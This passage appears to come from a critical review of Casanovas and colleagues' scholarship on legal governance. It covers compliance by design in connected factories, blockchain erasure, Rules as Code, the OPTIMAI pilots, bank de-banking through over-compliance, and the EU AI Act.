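The 2022 article applies these ideas to the Internet of Things (everyday and industrial objects with sensors and network connections) and to Industry 4.0 (the use of such objects in manufacturing). Casanovas and colleagues argue that a middle-out approach, which concerns where rules come from, needs an "inside-out" complement, which concerns where checking begins. They write that compliance in a connected factory "cannot be checked externally", and that checking has to start within the flow of data and then reach outside supervisors, with the courts as a last resort.

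Rules operate at three layers of such a system: perception, network and application. For example, a camera that looks for faulty parts on a production line might also film the workers. At the perception layer, the camera could blur faces before it stores anything. At the network layer, the system could block the transfer of footage to an unauthorised server. At the application layer, it could stop a manager from using the footage to rank employees. An inspector who arrived a month later could find out what had gone wrong, but could not retrieve footage that had already been sent elsewhere.

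This is a good argument for starting with internal checks, but it doesn't show that outside checks are impossible. Inspectors can examine logs, test the camera and interview the workers. They also need to do this because the company that runs the internal check controls the evidence it produces.

The authors add that any such system has social, legal and technical dimensions. The technical dimension mediates between the other two by using formal languages and metrics to connect legal provisions with descriptions of what people do. In the factory, the workers' expectations of privacy belong to the social dimension and data protection law to the legal one, and the blurring software has to satisfy both.

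Near its end, the article separates driving systems from enabling systems. Driving systems carry norms into practice and include the hard law, policy, soft law and ethics of the 2019 quadrant. Enabling systems concern what people can do for themselves within a regulatory system. The article calls this empowerment and distinguishes it from holding a right or a legal power. For example, if a tenant has a statutory right to a copy of her payment records, the statute is a driving system, while a tool that lets her download the records, spot an overcharge and open a dispute is an enabling system. The article's own examples are platforms for political participation and online dispute resolution, which it says widened access to justice with little or no help from governments.

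The distinction draws attention to rights that exist on paper but are too difficult to use. It remains a sketch, as the authors acknowledge, and includes no measure of empowerment. The article also understates how much the two kinds of system depend on each other. If the tenant has no right to her records, the landlord can remove the download tool whenever she starts winning disputes.

### A ledger with nobody in charge

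The paper's clearest example of a technology that existing law doesn't fit is the public blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers and designed so that nobody can alter past entries undetected. Anyone may take part in a "permissionless" one. But the GDPR requires a clear allocation of responsibilities and gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances.

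If a landlord recorded rent payments on such a chain, a former tenant who wanted her entry erased might have nobody to ask, because the landlord could not delete it and the people running the other computers would not know her.

Casanovas and colleagues list proposed remedies, including codes of conduct, certification, agreements between regulators and companies, and hashing. In a common version of hashing, the landlord keeps the record in an ordinary database and puts only a short digital fingerprint of it on the chain. He can then delete the record, but the fingerprint remains. This helps with erasure but does not settle who is responsible for the chain.

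The authors still considered the problem unsolved in 2022, so it cannot support their conclusion that solutions rest mainly on frameworks of legal governance. What it shows is that a statutory duty achieves little when nobody is in a position to perform it. Primavera De Filippi's work, which they cite, suggests a more practical starting point. She argues that even a supposedly trustless blockchain depends on the people who maintain and govern the network, so a regulator could begin by identifying them.

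### Legislation without interpretation

Since 2018, officials in New Zealand, Australia, Canada, France and elsewhere have promoted "Rules as Code", the drafting of legislation in a form computers can process. In 2021, the consultancy Gartner wrote that machine-readable legislation eliminates "the room for interpretation" between what a legislature intends and what officials carry out.

Casanovas, de Koker and Hashmi regard this assumption as part of the problem. They support and have worked on machine-readable law, but deny that its purpose is to replace human institutions. In their model of compliance through design, people interpret the legal and ethical provisions before anyone encodes them, and later monitor the results.

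They are right about interpretation. As with the word "necessary" in the GDPR, encoding only moves the decision about meaning to an earlier stage, and often to a different person. The programmer's reading applies to everyone at once, and may be harder to see than an official's. Gartner's position does reflect a reasonable concern that officials can use their discretion to interpret rules arbitrarily. The Dutch legal scholar Johan Wolswinkel suggested in 2020 that a right to algorithmic decisions might reduce that danger. His later work is more guarded. In *The Rule of Tech?*, Kutscher and Wolswinkel (2025) conclude that legislation is increasingly subject to a "rule of tech" alongside the rule of law, and that the traditional virtues of the legislative process still matter.

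### Four meanings of "meta-rule of law"

Casanovas has kept the term "meta-rule of law" for a decade, but its meaning has moved.

| Year | Main meaning |
|---|---|
| 2015 | a new layer of machine-readable regulation, and also the safeguards that this layer lacks |
| 2019 | protections of the substantive rule of law, embedded in the languages of the Web of Data |
| 2022 | those protections extended beyond the nation-state |
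| 2025 | rule-of-law principles represented in logic, algorithms or computer languages |

In the 2025 handbook chapter, Casanovas and colleagues explain that "meta" means "beyond" and that the rules in question are "not rules about rules, but through rules". A rule about rules might state who can amend a platform's terms. A protection that works through rules might be an instruction in the platform's software that blocks deletion of a tenant's records while her complaint is open.

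These meanings do not form one concept. From 2019 on, they share the idea of expressing rule-of-law protections in formal languages, which the 2022 article keeps alongside its new emphasis. But reach beyond the state is a separate property. A national tax office could build a right of appeal into its software without crossing any border, while a human rights treaty protects people across borders without any software. The first of the 2015 meanings differs even more, because it refers to a layer of machine-readable rules, which the protections are supposed to restrain.

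Representing a principle is also not enough to protect anyone. A right of appeal written in flawless logic, in a file that no system uses, would meet the 2025 definition but not the 2019 one. The 2019 meaning is the most useful of the four because it requires the protection to be part of a working system.

### Who answers for a network?

The sociologist Wolf Heydebrand used "legal governance" as a term of criticism. In his account, the formal law of the nineteenth century gave way to the regulatory state of the twentieth, which used law to solve particular social problems. Globalisation and privatisation then brought in a third style, which relies on bargaining within informal networks and suits corporations. He wrote that such networks "by definition, cannot be held accountable" to elected or otherwise legitimate authorities.

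This is a serious objection to a theory that relies on negotiation among many stakeholders. Casanovas and colleagues reply that Heydebrand overgeneralizes, and that his "substantive" law leaves out the fundamental rights that lawyers normally include in the term. They propose to keep the structure of the substantive rule of law without his history of it. They also accept part of his warning, writing that corporate and public regulation are different and that platforms and blockchains should be open to public scrutiny.

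In their reply, the authors correct Heydebrand's terminology but do not answer his objection. Saying that platforms should be accountable does not give anyone the power to hold them to account. The authors rely on the active participation of the people subject to the rules, but being consulted is much weaker than being able to overturn a decision or remove those who made it. They also expressly set aside "the problem of sovereignty", by which they mean the foundations of power and authority, which was Heydebrand's subject.

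The 2019 work contained a better answer to Heydebrand, whose "by definition" is too strong because legislatures can attach negotiated rules to public authority. AI4People cites a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms and their business users, under which companies draw up codes of conduct and dispute procedures, public bodies monitor the results, and legislators can tighten the law if they are poor. Heydebrand's criticism still applies to informal networks that have no such statute linking them to elected institutions.

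Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal philosopher in Brussels, worries about code replacing legal texts. She set out her concerns in 2018 and at a 2021 seminar that the 2022 article cites, and most fully in the opening chapter of *Research Study on Text-Driven Law* (Diver, Duarte and colleagues 2023). She holds that the ambiguity of natural language is a benefit, because it lets people contest a reading of the law that harms them until an independent court settles the matter. Software fixes its developers' reading in advance, and lawyers may not know that there was a choice. She therefore wants checks and balances built into the software itself, so that they do not depend on the goodwill of the people who build or use it.

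Hildebrandt's concern is also practical. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, violated the right to privacy because the benefits of catching fraud did not outweigh the intrusion and the lack of transparency. Hildebrandt recommends that people subject to automated decisions have an "objection" or "appeal" button within reach, and that a competent human being handle their objections and appeals.

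The 2022 article accepts much of this. It treats logic and formal rules as necessary but insufficient for legality, which is compatible with the view in the *Conclusions* of COHUBICOL, Hildebrandt's research project, that law is a practice of argument. It also insists on human intervention, but the people who interpret the rules and monitor the results may all work for the organisation that runs the system. A worker whom the factory's software has wrongly ranked needs a way to make someone outside the company review the decision, and the article provides for this only through external supervisors and, eventually, the courts. Those bodies can help her only if she learns that the software ranked her and can obtain the rule it used. Inside-out governance would meet Hildebrandt's objection if it guaranteed both, but the article does not include such a guarantee.

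## Testing compliance in AI-run settings: work since 2022

Since 2022 Casanovas and his co-authors have been trying to turn legal governance into a procedure for checking whether a running system complies with the law. They build on the distinction they drew several years earlier between compliance by design and compliance through design.

### By design and through design

A lender that practises compliance by design might program its software to block a loan until two employees have approved it. Compliance through design also covers who interprets the law, who decides hard cases, and how the people subject to the system respond.

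In *Legal compliance by design (LCbD) and through design (LCtD)*, Casanovas, González-Conejero and de Koker (2017) had already paired the two terms. A year later, Hashmi, Casanovas and de Koker defined them more fully in *Legal Compliance Through Design* and surveyed the research, analysing 289 of the 324 articles they collected. Most of these articles dealt with corporate and administrative rules, often simple yes-or-no requirements, and seldom mentioned constitutional principles such as proportionality.

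The survey's most striking figure is that 52% of 106 coded hard-law concepts scored zero on the Jaccard coefficient. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the literature did not discuss these concepts, but a zero score does not establish this. The coefficient divides the number of cases where two concepts appear together by the number where at least one appears, so two concepts that each come up often, but never together, score zero. (The formula printed in the paper also has the wrong numerator, though this may be only a slip in the text.) The survey was also restricted to publications on compliance, where a focus on business is to be expected.

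Casanovas and colleagues regard the two approaches as overlapping parts of a continuum. In their 2025 handbook chapter, they write that legal compliance "cannot be hard-coded but can be partially automated". One of their examples is the rule that an employer should not impinge on employees' rights. A program can check that a shift stays within the legal maximum, but it cannot apply the general rule until someone has listed the rights, worked out which of them a machine affects and settled any conflicts. *Towards a Design Science Research Process for Legal Compliance by Design* (2024), by a different team, supports the last point, arguing that several legal provisions often apply to the same product and that only legal reasoning can resolve the tensions between them.

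Compliance by design fails when a process breaks a coded rule, but compliance through design covers so much that it is hard to tell when a project has failed at it.

### A method in three steps

*A Three Steps Methodological Approach to Legal Governance Validation* (Casanovas, Hashmi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for testing legal governance, and the handbook chapter expands it. The method is meant to produce a "smart legal ecosystem", in which connected machines do part of the regulating and compliance happens in real time.

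Analysts first choose the hard law, policies, soft law and ethical principles that apply to a platform. For a factory with cameras, these might include data protection law, safety law, a security standard and the company's own rules. Some relevant rules exist only in what people do, and the authors acknowledged in 2024 that extracting rules from either texts or behaviour was still difficult.

**Running the meta-model.** A meta-model is a general template from which analysts build a model for one platform. At this stage people interpret the sources and decide which parts software can check. Ethical principles serve as a filter because they apply to an AI device in any jurisdiction. The intended result is ecological validity. In 2019 this was one of four kinds of validity, but it is now the combined product of positive, formal, composite and "empirical" validity. Empirical validity is the degree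 to which people put the model into practice. In the 2024 paper it is also part of the composite index, so it would be counted twice.

Finally, analysts draw a causal-loop model, a diagram whose arrows show which conditions strengthen or weaken others, and by how much. For example, if a factory tells its workers exactly when cameras are recording, they might be more willing to report faults, and better fault reports might make it easier to prove compliance. The diagram would show these links, but evidence for them would require a comparison, such as one between shifts that were told and shifts that were not. The authors describe no such comparison, and they leave metrics and coding to a later stage.

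They also separate legal validity from the validation of compliance. As in 2019, legal validity is a property of the whole regulatory system. Validation is the technical process of checking what the system does as it runs. A tamper-proof log might confirm that every camera followed its programmed settings, even though the decision to film the workers at all was unlawful.

Casanovas and colleagues ask how and at what stage human interpretation can be combined with real-time checks, and say that designers must answer this separately for each system. If people settle the interpretation beforehand, the real-time check is ordinary compliance by design. If the machine waits for a person to decide, it no longer works in real time. If someone reviews its action afterwards, any harm may already have happened.

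### Three factories

The main test case is OPTIMAI, an EU-funded project on manufacturing without defects. In *Building a Smart Legal Ecosystem for Industry 5.0*, Casanovas dates it to 2021–2023 and describes three industrial pilots. Two of them use digital twins, virtual copies that exchange data with a real machine or process.

| Product | What the pilot does |
|---|---|
| Antennas | measures efficiency losses and simulates production on a digital twin of the plant |
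| Electronic components | detects defects and helps operators recalibrate machines through augmented-reality displays |
| Hydraulic power units for lifts | uses digital twins and AI models to trace the causes of poor performance |

The handbook chapter sorts the same work by technology, into sensors for quality inspection, augmented-reality glasses and digital twins.

OPTIMAI's engineers designed the factory system around two feedback loops. In one, software in the cloud reads data from the machines and sends back new settings. In the other, it analyses the data and presents the results to supervisors, who can intervene. Casanovas and his co-authors propose a third, "normative" loop that would run alongside these two and check their operation against the applicable rules.

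In the lift pilot, for example, when a power unit fails a test, an operator recalibrates it and tests it again, but only experienced operators know what to change. With a digital twin, production managers could try different settings virtually and transfer the best ones to the real line. OPTIMAI's ethical and legal requirements for such systems cover data protection; security, health and safety; equality; human oversight and accountability; and effects on work and skills.

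The publications do not give a run-time legal rule for this pilot, but the team could derive one using the method. It would select the requirement of human oversight from the sources and might interpret it to mean that a production manager must approve new settings before they reach the line. The software would then block any unapproved transfer. For the causal step, testers could insert some bad settings and count how many the managers rejected. If the managers approved everything, the factory would comply with the coded rule but have no real oversight.

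Other requirements cannot be checked at run time. Casanovas wants operators to report whether wearable devices have changed how they see their own behaviour at work, which takes interviews or surveys.

The published work is far from demonstrating a working normative loop. Casanovas reports requirements, risk analyses and impact assessments, but no compliance scores. The 2024 paper says that the causal model "could be tested" in OPTIMAI's scenarios. The handbook chapter says that it "is being tested", again without results, and acknowledges that its authors know of no legal system that fully operates this way. Because the project's legal reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how far the work went.

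Results would also matter to manufacturers, since a company that has to pay for a third loop will want to know what it detects. In Casanovas's experience, manufacturers resist ethical requirements because of the cost and the lack of established practice, rather than on moral grounds.

### From habit to rule

The handbook chapter describes unwritten rules using a "grammar of institutions" that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995. In their scheme, a shared strategy is a statement of who does what under which conditions. Adding "must", "may" or "must not" makes it a norm, and adding a penalty as well makes it a rule.

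In the lift factory, "operators retest a unit after recalibrating it" is a shared strategy, "operators must retest it" is a norm, and "operators must retest it or lose their certification" is a rule. One later extension of this work, Montes, Osman and Sierra's Action Situation Language, turns a set of such rules into a formal game, so an analyst can examine how changing one rule would affect people's choices.

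This could supply some of the precision that the causal step lacks. It does not show whether a system is legal, because a private group can make a rule, in Crawford and Ostrom's sense, without state backing. Casanovas and colleagues therefore treat Ostrom's framework as a social model and rely on their own method to establish whether a system is "truly" legal.

### Is everything an ecosystem?

Nabyla Daidj complained in 2021 that everything now becomes an ecosystem "without any real justification or analysis". In her view, a business ecosystem is a network of organisations that obeys certain rules, and the "legal ecosystem", as writers generally present it, does not fit this description.

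The authors answer that the term is becoming more common among researchers who study regulatory models. The authors use it to mean the knowledge needed to build regulation into platforms and robots, so that a stable social system can develop from interactions between people and machines.

The first part of this answer does not address Daidj's complaint, which was that the word had spread. The second part helps, but the chapter defines a legal ecosystem to include lawmakers, judges, police, companies and ordinary citizens, at every level from local to international. That seems to leave out almost nothing connected with law. A smart legal ecosystem is a narrower idea, because it requires rules embedded in machines and compliance in real time. An observer could check whether a factory has one, although the chapter has no complete example to offer so far.

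### Language models and legal culture

The handbook chapter allows analysts to use language models, under supervision, to explore legal sources. It bases this caution on an earlier experiment, reported in *Generative AI and the Rule of Law* (2023), in which Casanovas, Hashmi and Poblet asked ChatGPT, a writing assistant running GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude how to model the rule of law. They used no metrics and said they wanted to explore the answers rather than evaluate them.

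They found ChatGPT's answers generally accurate and better than those most of their students would have given. But they saw an "obvious" cultural bias, because the GPT-4 essay listed judicial review as a crucial component. They regard judicial review as an American common-law device, parallel to the principle of legality in European civil law.

This is a poor example because the essay defined judicial review as a check on whether laws are constitutional, and many European constitutional courts make this check. Kelsen himself helped design the Austrian court that received this power in 1920. The general worry is more convincing, because a model reflects its training data and legal institutions differ between countries. But one question put to a few systems in 2023 is too little evidence to judge how large the problem was then, let alone how large it is in current models.

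Casanovas and colleagues suggest two safeguards. One is semantic injection, which supplies a model with facts from an outside source, such as a knowledge graph made of three-part statements. A graph of Spanish law could include the fact that a mediation agreement becomes enforceable through a notary. The other is careful prompting, including prompts that lead the model through steps of moral reasoning. They note that semantic injection can depend on templates that people must write and maintain by hand, and may not scale well. The analyst must also choose which country's law to supply, since a model given only Spanish law will base its answers on that law even where it doesn't apply.

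The paper also discusses the "constitution" that Anthropic used to train Claude, a list of principles that the model used to criticise and revise its own answers. The paper notes that the word is a technical term here and has no connection with legal theory. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a document that explains why Claude should act in certain ways. The paper's point also applies to the new document, because a company still writes the text.

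### When a bank complies too much

Most compliance software checks for breaches, but an organisation can also do harm by going further than the law requires. Banks must identify their customers and watch for money laundering and terrorist financing, and some respond by closing accounts or turning people away. *The global divide on de-banking* (Euronews, 2025) describes this practice, known as de-banking, as a political battlefield.

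De Koker and Casanovas (2024) examine the link with over-compliance in their chapter *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*. They place banks' responses on a scale from non-compliance through liberal and conservative compliance to over-compliance. Their evidence comes from a 2011 study in South Africa, where the law allowed simpler identity checks for a basic account aimed at people on low incomes. Many banks did not use this freedom, and the researchers interviewed compliance officers to find out why.

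They identified fourteen drivers. Where a regulation was unclear, officers designed procedures to satisfy every reading that a court or regulator might adopt. Some expected stricter law and did not want to pay for changing their systems twice. Others found it easier to apply one strict procedure to all customers. One officer said, "It is right and desirable that banks should be conservative."

Each of these reasons makes sense for the bank, but acting on them harms other people. A bank might keep demanding proof of address from a customer in informal housing who has none, although the law no longer requires it. De Koker and Casanovas explain that excluded customers move to cash or less regulated services, where they face more crime and the authorities can see less. A rule against money laundering may therefore make laundering easier. The interviews show why banks behaved this way, but they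 do not measure how many people lost access or how much laundering moved into cash.

Since 2012, the international standards have required banks to match their checks to the risk, which ought to leave more room for simple procedures. The authors conclude that the broad drivers of over-compliance are still relevant, and advise regulators who want less de-banking not to strengthen them. De-banking also affects non-profit organisations. According to ECNL's *How de-risking creates compliance risks for banks* (2026), a forthcoming EU directive on corporate due diligence may make banks liable for denying services to legitimate non-profits.

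The three-step method is recommended by its authors for customer identification in banking. There, a checking system that counts only breaches would give a perfect score to a bank that turns away every doubtful customer. The handbook chapter includes over-compliance among the grades to be measured, but it gives no formula that would lower a bank's score for refusing customers it could legally serve.

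### Who chooses the technical means?

The Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act left providers to choose the technical means, and the authors worry that compliance with ethical principles may therefore come to depend on how a provider interprets them. They add that the final text relies on regulatory sandboxes to control providers' discretion.

Sandboxes are a limited control, because providers enter them voluntarily. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets other limits. A system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider that does not follow such a standard must describe its own solution in the technical documentation, which the authorities can inspect. But for most high-risk uses the Act lists, including employment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The concern is therefore partly justified, because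 the same company may choose how to meet the requirements and then judge whether its approach is good enough.

In a factory like OPTIMAI's, a tool that only finds faulty parts would not normally fall under the employment heading. It would if the manager used it to evaluate the operators, and the provider would then have to build in human oversight and keep logs. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed these duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
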